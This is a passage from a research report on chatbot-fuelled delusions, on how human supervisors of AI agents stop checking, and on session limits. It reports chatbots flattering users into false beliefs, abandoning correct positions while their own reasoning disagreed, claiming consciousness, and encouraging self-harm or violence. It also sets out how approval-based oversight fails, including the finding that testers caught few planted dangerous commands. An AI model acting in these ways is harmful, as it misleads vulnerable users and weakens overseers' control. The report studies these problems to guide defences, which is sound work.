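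After either side expressed romantic interest, the conversation continued, on average, more than twice as long as it did after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be conscious, it continued more than 50% longer. These messages may have kept people talking, but people who were already absorbed may also have been more likely to bring up love and consciousness.

The chatbots also responded badly to some people in danger. One of the 19 people died by suicide, and users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, and encouraged or assisted it in about 10%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

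Moore and colleagues had no logs from unharmed users. Those users may see just as much flattery, so the percentages do not show what made these 19 people different.

#### Who influenced whom

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used logs from 19 people to examine whether the chatbots were leading users or merely echoing them. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes further delusional messages more likely, and this influence fades as the conversation continues. Converted from the paper's logarithmic scale, the average influences were:

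| Influence | Increase in the odds of a delusional message | Turns until one message's influence halves |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 3.0 times | 2.5 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.5 times | 2.4 |
| Chatbot on the user | 1.5 times | 0.8 |
| User on the chatbot | 1.3 times | 0.5 |

A delusional message from the user had a strong immediate effect on the chatbot that soon faded. Over a whole conversation, the largest influence was the chatbot's tendency to stay consistent with what it had already written. The statistical model fitted the logs much worse when it left out chatbots' influence on users.

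This analysis shows which messages tended to follow which, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. If a user returned to the same theory every evening, delusional messages from both sides would cluster together even if the chatbot's replies had no effect on the user's beliefs.

### How agreement can mislead a rational person

It is tempting to think that only careless or irrational people could be misled in this way. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, argue against this with a mathematical model. An ideal Bayesian is someone who revises their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires:

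new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the belief is true / chance of the evidence if it is false)

Suppose a user is unsure whether vaccines are dangerous, and in fact they are safe. In the model, any single news item has a 60% chance of pointing to danger if vaccines are dangerous and a 40% chance if they are safe. An item that points to danger therefore multiplies the odds by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. If the user starts with even odds and the chatbot keeps supplying such items, the user's confidence rises quickly:

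| Items pointing to danger | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds that vaccines are dangerous | 1 | 1.5 | 3.4 | 11.4 | 130 |
| Confidence that they are dangerous | 50% | 60% | 77% | 92% | 99% |

An impartial chatbot would usually correct a false belief, because 60% of its items of evidence would point to safety. A sycophantic one picks or invents an item that supports whatever the user has just said. In the model, users voice each view in proportion to their confidence in it, so someone 60% confident in the false view voices it 60% of the time. Each time they do, the chatbot agrees, which makes them more confident and more likely to voice it again.

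Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic, half of the simulated users became at least 99% confident in a false belief at some point, compared with almost none when it was impartial. A chatbot that was sycophantic in only 10% of its replies still misled more users than an impartial one.

Making the chatbot truthful helped but did not solve the problem, because it could still choose which truths to mention. In the simulations, it chose between two true news items each time. Even though vaccines were safe, at least one item would point to danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). If the chatbot always chose the item that agreed more with the user, a user more than about 71% confident that vaccines were dangerous would mostly see evidence for that view.

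Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. They could detect and discount heavy flattery, but moderate flattery still misled some of them.

#### What the model leaves out

The unwarned users are rational in only a limited sense, since they wrongly assume the chatbot is impartial. In the model, every reply also counts as new evidence, whereas an ideal reasoner would give little weight to the fiftieth repetition of the same reassurance. The model's users also cannot consult friends, newspapers or a second chatbot.

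The result also depends on the person starting at even odds. Someone who gives an idea a 1 in 1,000 chance would need 29 more supporting items than opposing ones to become 99% confident, and would hardly ever mention the idea to the chatbot. The model is therefore better at explaining how someone becomes convinced about an open question than how they come to take an outlandish idea seriously.

The unwarned users don't become easier to persuade either. Each supporting item multiplies their odds by 1.5, whether it is the first or the fiftieth, so the cumulative effect can be very large even though their susceptibility stays the same. Users who detect flattery become harder to persuade, because they give the chatbot's later replies less weight.

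### How the chatbot changes

The chatbot's behaviour can also change as a conversation grows. A language model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so a long exchange about a secret discovery can make the model more likely to continue in the same way. In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged a related problem in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement about users in distress. According to THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025), the company said its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones.

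OpenAI has since claimed that an updated GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in longer, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. In May 2026, the company announced further changes designed to catch risks that emerge gradually, in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*.

#### Giving in to a persistent user

Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, tested whether models hold on to a correct position when a mistaken user keeps arguing. A language model played the user and tried a new argument each turn, for up to 25 turns. One set of 100 questions assumed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. Another 100 assumed a stereotype. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the false claim or stereotype:

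| | False claims, within 5 turns | Within 10 | Within 25 | Stereotypes, within 5 turns | Within 10 | Within 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 93% | 97% | 41% | 54% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 76% | 92% | 30% | 46% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 62% | 74% | 9% | 15% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 45% | 65% | 0% | 10% | 20% |

The percentages for false claims include a few questions, between 2 and 8 per model, that the model got wrong before any pressure.

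A five-turn test would have made these models look much more reliable than they are. But the totals are cumulative, so they can only rise as a conversation gets longer, just as the suspect's overall chance of confessing rose while the chance in each hour stayed at 2%.

If the models weakened as the conversation went on, they should have failed on a growing share of the false claims they had not yet failed on. GPT-5.6 Terra failed on 25 of the 100 claims in the first five turns, 20 of the remaining 75 in the next five (27%), and 8 of the remaining 55 in the five after that (15%). Gemini 3.1 Pro got worse at first, failing on 42 of its remaining 49 claims between turns 6 and 10. After the tenth turn, however, all four models failed at a lower rate than before, perhaps because they had already failed on the claims where they were easiest to sway.

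Some of the models in the study write out their reasoning, which the researchers could read. In 50% to 89% of the failures analysed, that reasoning still contained the correct position. The models often agreed with the user even though their reasoning contradicted what the user said, which resembles compliance in people more than a change of belief.

#### The same message with a longer history

A better way to isolate the effect of length is to give a model the same message with more or less of the preceding conversation. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) did this with real conversations from 18 people who had experienced delusions. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%.

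Each additional 100 messages also raised the share of chatbot replies with delusional content by about 4 percentage points, and the share in which the chatbot expressed a bond with the user or claimed to be conscious or a person by about 6 points. These increases remained after the researchers accounted for how often the chatbot had already behaved that way. The additional messages had no clear effect on sycophancy, so these behaviors can increase over a long conversation without the chatbot flattering the user more.

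Newer models do not always produce less delusional content. In the main test, which used up to 20 messages of history, such content appeared in about 50% of GPT-4o's replies and 16% of GPT-5.4's, but in 64% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

A longer conversation history can also make a model respond more safely. In *"AI Psychosis" in Context* (2026), Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues gave five models up to 116 turns of a conversation with a fictional user who came to believe that reality was a simulation. When they had more of the conversation, GPT-4o, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro tended to respond less safely, while Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant intervened more firmly. The extra history gave every model more delusional text to imitate, but also more evidence that the user was unwell.

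Some models take a long time to recognise signs that a user may be mentally unwell. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a fictional user who was gradually becoming psychotic. Claude Haiku 4.5 first described the user's experiences as a possible mental health problem on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, never did. GPT-5.1 Instant never advised the user to step away from the chatbot, even after it recognised the problem.

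The subject of a conversation may matter as much as its length. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that several models drifted from their usual assistant-like character when users pressed them about whether the models were conscious. One model, Qwen 3 32B, uncritically supported a user's growing belief in a new theory of AI sentience. When the researchers kept its internal activity closer to its normal range, it expressed doubt instead. Such drift could help explain why claims of consciousness were so common in the chat logs.

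### Whether long use is a cause or a symptom

Long conversations may be an early symptom of illness. Someone entering a manic episode may sleep little, feel full of ideas and talk for hours to a person or a chatbot. A lonely or frightened person may also turn to a chatbot more often. Heavy use and delusions would then occur together even if the chatbot had no effect. The review *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) therefore treats the link as an association whose cause nobody has established.

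Medical records give this objection some support. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) describes a study at Vanderbilt University Medical Center that identified 28 patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had apparently worsened existing symptoms in 64% of these cases, and it rarely triggered new ones. Another 28 had delusions about AI, though there was no evidence that they had used generative AI. People have long built new technologies into their delusions, so a delusion about a chatbot does not show that talking to one caused it.

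A chatbot that only worsens symptoms can still do serious harm, especially early in an illness. Of the patients whose psychosis was linked to chatbot use, 61% were having their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI but had apparently not used it. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people in the early stages are confused by what is happening to them and eager for answers. But first-episode patients may be younger and use chatbots more, which could also explain the difference.

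The timing of the cases is also ambiguous. Twenty-four of the 28 came after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024, and the researchers point to that model's known sycophancy. But more than half of the study period fell after that date, and chatbot use was growing quickly.

The Brooks case is harder to explain as an illness that would have developed anyway. Psychiatrists define delusions as beliefs that do not change in response to conflicting evidence, but Brooks changed his mind after Gemini contradicted ChatGPT. In this respect, he resembled the users in Chandra and colleagues' model, who reason sensibly from misleading evidence. One case cannot show how often this happens, and the stress of his divorce may have made him more vulnerable.

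UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* describes a study that may provide better evidence. Researchers at UCSF and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric histories and treatment records, which could show whether symptoms began before or after heavy use. Researchers could also study what happens when a company makes its chatbot less sycophantic. If delusional messages became less common among people who talked to it just as much as before, the chatbot's behaviour would probably be part of the cause.

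### How common such cases are

The most careful count comes from the Vanderbilt study, which found 28 cases among 215,712 people who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, or about 1 in 7,700. The true rate may be higher, because the study could identify only patients whose medical notes mentioned AI.

A Danish study found a higher rate, but it also counted harms other than psychosis. PsyPost reports that researchers searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, and Moore and colleagues report that a chatbot may have harmed 38 of them, or about 1 in 1,400.

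OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, as Nicholls and colleagues note. With 900 million users, that would be about 630,000 people a week. This figure includes people who would have had the same symptoms without ever using a chatbot, so it is not an estimate of how many people ChatGPT has harmed.

None of these figures gives the risk for someone who talks to a chatbot for hundreds of hours, because the studies do not include the number of people who do so. A problem that is rare among all users could be fairly common among the heaviest ones. For example, if half of the people in OpenAI's estimate were among the 1% who used ChatGPT most, 3.5% of those heavy users would show possible signs of psychosis or mania (0.5 × 0.07% / 1%). Even then, the figure would not show how many became ill because of the chatbot.

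## What does this mean for staff who supervise AI models every day?

For people who supervise AI every day, the greater risk is probably that they stop checking its work, not that its arguments persuade them. The best evidence comes from programming, where users approve nearly all of an AI agent's permission requests and seem to notice fewer dangerous ones as a session goes on. Reading false claims at work can also make staff slightly more likely to believe them, but a small change to the task seems to prevent this. Researchers do not appear to have tested whether supervisors become easier to persuade over months in the job.

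### The work and its scale

Several kinds of staff supervise AI models. Raters score a model's answers, and companies use the scores to train it. Testers try to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes by arguing with a model for hours. Safety evaluators read records of what a model did and help decide whether it is safe to release. Engineers give tasks to AI agents and approve or refuse the actions the agents propose.

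The risks differ by job. Evaluators may read a model's explanation of its own conduct, which could persuade them that it did nothing wrong. Raters and testers may see the same false claims many times. Engineers mostly see short requests with hardly any argument, so the main danger is that engineers will approve requests without reading them.

Reviewing has become a large part of engineers' work at the companies that build AI. *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (Montoro, 2026) describes the prospectus that Anthropic filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed the work. The prospectus does not define a contribution, so the percentage may count trivial changes along with important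 ones.

The average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024, according to Europa Press's *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). At that rate, an engineer who contributed 100 lines a day in 2024 would now contribute 4,500, which would take more than six hours to read at five seconds a line.

About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic in August, according to *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* (Huamani, 2026). If each agent asked for one approval an hour, and each approval took a minute, Anthropic would need 500 people working only on approvals. Companies therefore have to choose what people review. The programmer Simon Willison says the team behind Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, still reviews critical changes by hand but increasingly relies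 on automated review for less central parts of the product.

Engineers who use these agents also spend far more time with AI than participants in most persuasion experiments, who talk with it for about ten minutes. Anthropic found that Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool.

### When people stop checking

People's attention fades during monitoring work even when nobody is trying to persuade them. The British psychologist Norman Mackworth showed this in 1948, in research prompted by the problems of wartime radar operators. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, equal steps and responded whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter during the rest of a two-hour session.

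Automation complacency, which means checking a system less when it has usually been right, has a different cause. In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained that it arises mainly when people have several tasks at once and neglect the automated one to attend to those that seem to need them. Parasuraman and Manzey found it in experts as well as beginners, and simple practice did not overcome it.

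These two problems need different remedies. A break should help someone whose attention has faded, but it will not change an engineer's belief that the agent is nearly always right.

#### Approval habits

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission to act but reject 39% of the plans it proposes. This may be partly because people have preferences about plans, while a permission request usually concerns a routine command. But these requests can also arrive hundreds of times a day, which makes it hard to think about each one.

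Some users avoid the requests altogether. Among active users of the text-terminal version, 49.5% have written a rule that lets certain commands run without approval. About a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

A high approval rate does not prove that staff are careless, because if 99 out of 100 requests are safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. A better measure is how often staff notice the dangerous requests.

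Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do programming tasks, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

The dangerous command replaced an ordinary request and came with no special argument in its favour, so the testers' mistake looks like a failure to check rather than a result of persuasion.

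The number of earlier requests may not explain the whole decline. People who click through requests quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner, so the late group could include a higher share of careless testers. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and may have cared less about damage than engineers normally do. Anthropic used the results to justify replacing most approval requests in its product with an automatic check. Even so, the testers caught so few dangerous commands that real engineers could catch four times as many and still miss nearly half.

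#### What experienced users do

People give an agent more freedom as they gain experience, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with about 750 sessions. New users interrupted 5% of turns (stretches of work by the agent), while experienced users interrupted about 9%.

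Anthropic suggests that experienced users still supervise AI agents but do it differently, letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often than less experienced ones. Experienced users still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted.

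The rise in interruptions could also follow from the change in how people supervise. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent when it asks for approval, so they have less need to interrupt. Not every interruption is a sign of careful checking, either. People most often interrupted to correct the agent or give it missing technical information (32% of cases), but in 17% they interrupted because it was slow, stuck or doing too much.

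Intervening less can be sensible if the agent has improved. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A company cannot tell from approval and interruption rates alone whether staff have become complacent. It also needs to know how many errors they miss.

### When reviewing a claim makes it more believable

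Raters and testers may come to believe some of the false claims they read. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* (Lin, Savio and colleagues, 2024) tested this with content moderators, who do similar work when they decide whether posts break an online platform's rules. Some moderators had told a journalist that their work had made them doubt parts of the history of the Holocaust or the official account of the September 11 attacks.

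In the first experiment, 199 moderators, mostly from India and the Philippines, rated how interesting they found 16 headlines about COVID-19. After an unrelated task, they judged the accuracy of these headlines and 32 new ones. They rated 48.5% of the repeated headlines as true, compared with 45.3% of the new ones. Repetition had a similar effect on true and false headlines.

The 7.1% increase given in the abstract is relative to the 45.3%; the absolute difference was 3.2 percentage points after one earlier reading. The effect was about the same size among members of the public in the two countries, so job experience apparently neither protected the moderators nor made them more vulnerable. But this is only a comparison between groups, and moderators may differ from the public in other ways.

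In a second experiment with 239 moderators, Lin and colleagues asked some of them to judge how accurate each headline was, rather than how interesting, when they first saw it. Repetition did not make false headlines more believable to these moderators. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues also found that the effect disappeared when people focused on accuracy, whether they saw a little advertising or a lot (*The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing*, 2025).

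Asking people whether a statement is accurate helps only if they know enough to judge. The Psychologist describes experiments in which the question protected people from false statements about familiar subjects, such as which planet is closest to the sun, but not about obscure ones, such as the claim that Garfield was the twenty-first US president. For familiar subjects, it still protected people two days later, though other experiments suggest that the effect fades by then.

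A rater who scores an AI's answers for tone or helpfulness is much like a moderator who rates how interesting headlines are. Companies could ask raters to judge accuracy first and give them time to look up unfamiliar claims. A general notice that some answers may be false would probably help less, since Ye and colleagues found little evidence that such warnings work.

### The engineer who believed an AI was sentient

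Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, is the best-known supervisor to have come to believe that an AI was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. In 2021, he began testing LaMDA, a language model Google was developing, for discriminatory language, and he became convinced of its sentience during months of conversations with it. He made his claim public in June 2022, along with an edited transcript. Google placed him on leave and later dismissed him, saying he had broken its confidentiality rules.

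Lemoine may have been open to the idea from the start, so his conclusion about LaMDA may not be an effect of long exposure. He was a Christian priest who described himself as a mystic, and he said he based his conclusion on his religious beliefs, not on science. Nobody had measured his views before he started talking to the model. His questions may also have shaped its answers.

Google said hundreds of its researchers and engineers had talked with LaMDA, and that it knew of nobody else who had made such claims. Exposure alone therefore seems unlikely to produce this belief in most people. But few of the others may have talked with LaMDA for as long or about the same subjects, and some may have kept their opinions to themselves.

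The randomised trial by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence that a month of conversations with a warm AI can make AI seem more conscious.

### Whether seeing failures protects supervisors

Supervisors may be harder to persuade than ordinary users because they see so many AI failures. Testers routinely provoke these failures, and raters often compare a good answer with a bad one. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) cites experiments in which people followed an AI less after seeing it fail at the start. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, people also became more resistant after catching an AI arguing for a wrong answer.

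This protection depends on staff noticing the failures. A tester who sets out to make a model lie will usually know when it has lied, but an engineer who approves a harmful command without reading it learns nothing from the mistake unless something visibly breaks.

People can also become less cautious when an AI performs well. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people who learned after each decision whether they had been right relied on an AI more after repeatedly seeing that its advice was correct. As models improve, supervisors will see fewer failures, and the remaining errors may be harder to spot. An engineer who learned to distrust last year's model may reasonably trust the new one, but then be less prepared for its rare mistakes.

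### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who form their own opinion first should be less likely to adopt an AI's answer without thinking. Kokje and colleagues tested this by asking people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right on 92.5% of pairs. In one experiment, people could ask to see its answer, which they did for about 27% of pairs. When they decided without it, they did better on pairs the AI got wrong but worse on pairs it got right.

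In another experiment, 86 people did some of the task with the AI's answer on the screen from the start. For other pairs, they answered first and saw the AI's answer only if it disagreed with theirs, after which they could change their minds. Converted to errors per 1,000 pairs, the results were:

| | AI's answer shown from the start | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Person wrong, AI right | 56 | 40 |
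| Person and AI both wrong | 21 | 28 |
| Total errors | 77 | 68 |

The difference in overall accuracy could be due to chance. Answering first made people more likely to stick with their own answer, whether it was right or wrong. They kept their correct answer 84% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed, and their wrong answer 41% of the time when the AI correctly disagreed.

Answering before seeing the AI's advice also didn't help people notice mistakes that they and the AI had both made. Of the 28 errors that people shared with the AI, only 9 came from changing a correct answer to follow bad advice. In the other 19, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so there was no disagreement to prompt them to check their answer.

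The participants were not experts, and comparing photographs is quicker than reviewing code. An engineer cannot write a whole program before looking at the agent's version. The method seems better suited to safety evaluators, who could record a verdict on what a model did before reading its explanation. They might then hold on to a mistaken verdict, so another person should review cases where the model's explanation contains new facts.

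### Warnings and training

Warning people about an AI's errors seems to help, but not enough to make a faulty AI harmless. Vicente and Matute asked people to classify images of fictitious tissue samples as healthy or diseased. Participants classified 60 images with an AI that systematically made one type of mistake, and then 25 alone. The same researchers had previously shown that people keep making a biased AI's mistakes after they stop using it.

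In the first experiment, people told how often the AI was wrong were less likely to follow its bad advice or pick up its bias than people told how often it was right, even though the two figures contained the same information. In the second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias also reduced the bias people picked up.

In the third experiment, people who classified every sample without an AI made fewer errors than people who had its help, including those who had received a warning. But people could do this task well by themselves. Removing the AI would not be realistic for work that is too difficult or slow to do alone. A warning may also lose its effect when staff see it every morning, which these short experiments did not test.

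Training could help people better understand why an AI's answers can be misleading. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a game in which people play a language model going through three stages of training: predicting words, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that people would prefer. A control group watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then tried to get participants to donate to charity, hand over money for no good reason or choose a particular hotel.

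Across the 274 participants, the game lowered the AI's odds of success by 42%. If the AI persuaded half of the untrained group, it would persuade about 37% of the trained group (0.58 / 1.58). The result was barely statistically significant, and the true reduction in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, so greater distrust does not seem to explain the difference.

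The test took place shortly after the training, so it does not show how long the protection lasts. Professional supervisors may also gain less from the game because many already know how companies train models. The game would not make them read every permission request when they receive a hundred a day.

### Second reviewers and fewer requests

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors that the first one misses. Anthropic ran its automatic check on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the paid testers. The check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it allowed, so using both would have raised the total to 89.6%. If the testers had refused these 116 at the same rate as dangerous commands in general, they would have refused about 16.

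Two people may overlook the same things too. If each independently caught 14% of dangerous requests, together they would catch 26% (1 − 0.86²). The actual gain would probably be smaller, because a request that looks harmless to one engineer is likely to look harmless to another. Parasuraman and Manzey also reported that teams, like individuals, can follow automated advice too readily. A reviewer who sees that a colleague has already approved something may check it even less carefully.

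A second person may be more useful against persuasion. If one evaluator reads a model's argument and another sees only the record of the model's actions, the argument cannot influence the second evaluator. This would work best if they recorded their verdicts separately before discussing them. This arrangement is plausible, but none of these experiments tested it.

Companies can also ask people to approve fewer actions. With an automatic check, an engineer sees only the actions that seem risky and has more time for each. Among real sessions that Anthropic had flagged for a safety review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

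The automatic check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its errors could be harder to spot if people come to assume it catches everything. Anthropic continues to recommend that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Planted errors and rotation

Planted errors can show whether supervisors are still paying attention. Airport security services similarly add images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Anthropic's experiment shows that planted commands can measure how much people miss. However, each tester saw only one, so the experiment does not show whether planting them regularly would improve attention.

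There is some reason to expect that planting fake harmful requests would make supervisors more cautious. If they learned immediately that they had approved one, they would see failures that otherwise go unnoticed. The fakes would have to resemble real errors, though, or staff might learn to spot the fakes and little else. Too many fakes could also make people refuse safe requests.

Rotating staff addresses fading attention. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show the usual decline. But their task involved no automated system to trust. An engineer who is just as confident in an agent after a break may go back to approving everything.

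#### An example of a shift schedule

Suppose AI agents send 200 requests during an eight-hour day. One engineer could review them all, or two could take turns every two hours, so that each reviews 50 at a time and does other work in between. The comparison below rests on these assumptions:

- In each spell of reviewing, an engineer catches 17% of dangerous requests among the first 25, 11% among the next 25 and 5% after that. The first and last figures are from Anthropic's experiment, but the middle one and the cut-off points are guesses.
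- Dangerous requests are spread evenly through the day.
- Two hours of other work restores an engineer's attention completely.

A single engineer would then catch about 7% of the dangerous requests:

(25 × 17% + 25 × 11% + 150 × 5%) / 200 = 7.25%

Two engineers taking turns would catch 14%, the average of 17% and 11%. This assumes that their attention recovers completely between turns, which is the least certain assumption. If each engineer's second turn began at 11% and fell to 5% after 25 requests, they would catch 11% over the whole day.

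| Schedule | Dangerous requests caught |
|---|---|
| One engineer, 200 requests | 7% |
| Two engineers taking turns, full recovery | 14% |
| Two engineers taking turns, partial recovery | 11% |
| One engineer, 40 requests | 15% |

In the last row, an automatic check handles the routine requests and leaves 40 for a person. One engineer would then do about as well as two taking turns. That engineer would also have 12 minutes for each request instead of 2.4, and the calculation leaves out any benefit from the extra time.

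All of these percentages are low because the testers in Anthropic's experiment caught so little. Engineers working on their own projects may catch far more, and a company could test this by planting errors. With two planted requests a day, it would have 40 results after 20 working days. At the rates in the table, one engineer reviewing everything would catch about 3 of them, and two taking turns would catch about 6. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the company would need to combine results from many engineers or several months before choosing a schedule.

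## Would limits on session length protect people?

A limit on session length would probably help most when a long conversation has changed how the chatbot behaves, provided the limit also clears the conversation. It would do less for tired users, and it would hardly reduce a person's total exposure if they could immediately start another session. Most rules now in force only require a reminder, which users can ignore.

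### Limits that already exist

Microsoft set a strict limit on session length in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reports that the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into an unintended tone in sessions of 15 or more questions. In a second post, Microsoft announced a limit of 5 turns per session and 50 per day. It also cleared the conversation after each session so that the model would not get confused. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* describes a backlash on social media. Microsoft soon relaxed the cap and eventually allowed at least 10 turns per session and 120 per day, according to Windows Central's *Everything new for Bing*.

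Microsoft's cap was meant to keep the model on track. Later limits are mostly meant to protect the user:

| Limit | Who it covers | What happens | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | All users | A pop-up suggests a break during long sessions | August 2025 |
| New York law | Users of AI companions | A notice at the start and every three hours says the user is not talking to a human | 5 November 2025 |
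| Character.AI | Under-18s | Two hours a day at first, then no open-ended chat | 25 November 2025 for the full ban |
| California law | Users of companion chatbots whom the company knows to be minors | A reminder every three hours to take a break, and that the chatbot is not human | 1 January 2026 |
| Chinese rules | Users of AI services that offer continuing emotional interaction | A reminder every two hours to watch their usage time | 15 July 2026 |

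OpenAI uses a pop-up in ChatGPT to ask users whether "this is a good time for a break", with a button marked "Keep chatting" (*What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, 2025). The announcement does not give the session length that triggers the pop-up or any figures on how many people stop.

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, went further after several lawsuits accused it of endangering children. Fortune (2025) reports that the company first limited under-18s to two hours of chat a day, planned to lower that limit over the following weeks, and then ended their access to open-ended chat. It also introduced a system to check users' ages.

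The two American laws share a three-hour interval but differ in whom they cover and what they require. The New York State Senate's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2025) covers users of any age but does not mention breaks. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires a reminder to take a break, but only for known minors. An earlier version, which the California Assembly analysed in committee, would have required reminders without that restriction. It would also have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals or encouraging them to chat more, but the final law contains neither requirement. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026, according to LexBlog.

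China's rule also became milder. The draft, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025), would have made services tell people to pause after two hours. The final version, available in a law firm's Japanese translation, City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), only requires services to remind people to watch how long they have been using them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this reminder as a duty toward users who show signs of dependence, but the regulation's own article puts the two-hour rule in a separate sentence that applies to any continuous use.

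The Chinese and Californian rules both exclude tools that people use only for work, so an engineer who spends all day approving an AI agent's requests gets no reminder under either.

### Giving people a rest

A break should help people whose attention has faded, but with a session limit of two or three hours, they would wait a long time for one. In Mackworth's wartime research, people missed more signals after the first half-hour. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands after 50 requests, which can arrive well within two hours.

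A limit on session length also ignores how tired someone is when they begin. Someone who has already worked for ten hours might talk to a chatbot for only forty minutes and never reach the limit. Someone who starts chatting at 1 a.m. would get their first reminder to watch the time at 3 a.m. under the Chinese rule, and a Californian teenager starting at the same time would get theirs at 4 a.m. Lost sleep has clearer effects on false admissions and memory than a few hours of mental effort has on persuasion, so a reminder late at night would fit the evidence better than one after a fixed number of hours. English police rules protect a suspect's sleep as well as requiring breaks.

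Rest also has to be restful. Someone who closes a chatbot and opens their work email may come back no less tired.

### Clearing the conversation

The evidence for clearing long conversations is better. In *DelusionEval*, 350 extra messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30.0% to 41.1%. If clearing the conversation removed the whole effect of those messages, it would prevent about 27% of the failures:

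(41.1 − 30.0) / 41.1 ≈ 0.27

Clearing would not prevent the other 73%, so it is no substitute for a better model. It could also do harm with some models, because Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant responded more safely when they had more evidence that a user was unwell.

Clearing also works only if the old conversation stays out of the new one. Many chatbots now keep notes about their users, and OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* lists memory among the features that parents can turn off for their children. If a chatbot has noted that a user discovered a new branch of mathematics, a new session may start from that belief. The user can also bring the belief back by pasting in the theory and asking the chatbot to continue.

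None of the reminders in the table requires a company to clear the conversation. A user who clicks "Keep chatting" returns to the same conversation, and its history still shapes the chatbot's replies. Microsoft's cap did clear the conversation, which made it better designed for this purpose than the later reminders, although five turns was too short for many ordinary tasks.

### Interrupting an escalating exchange

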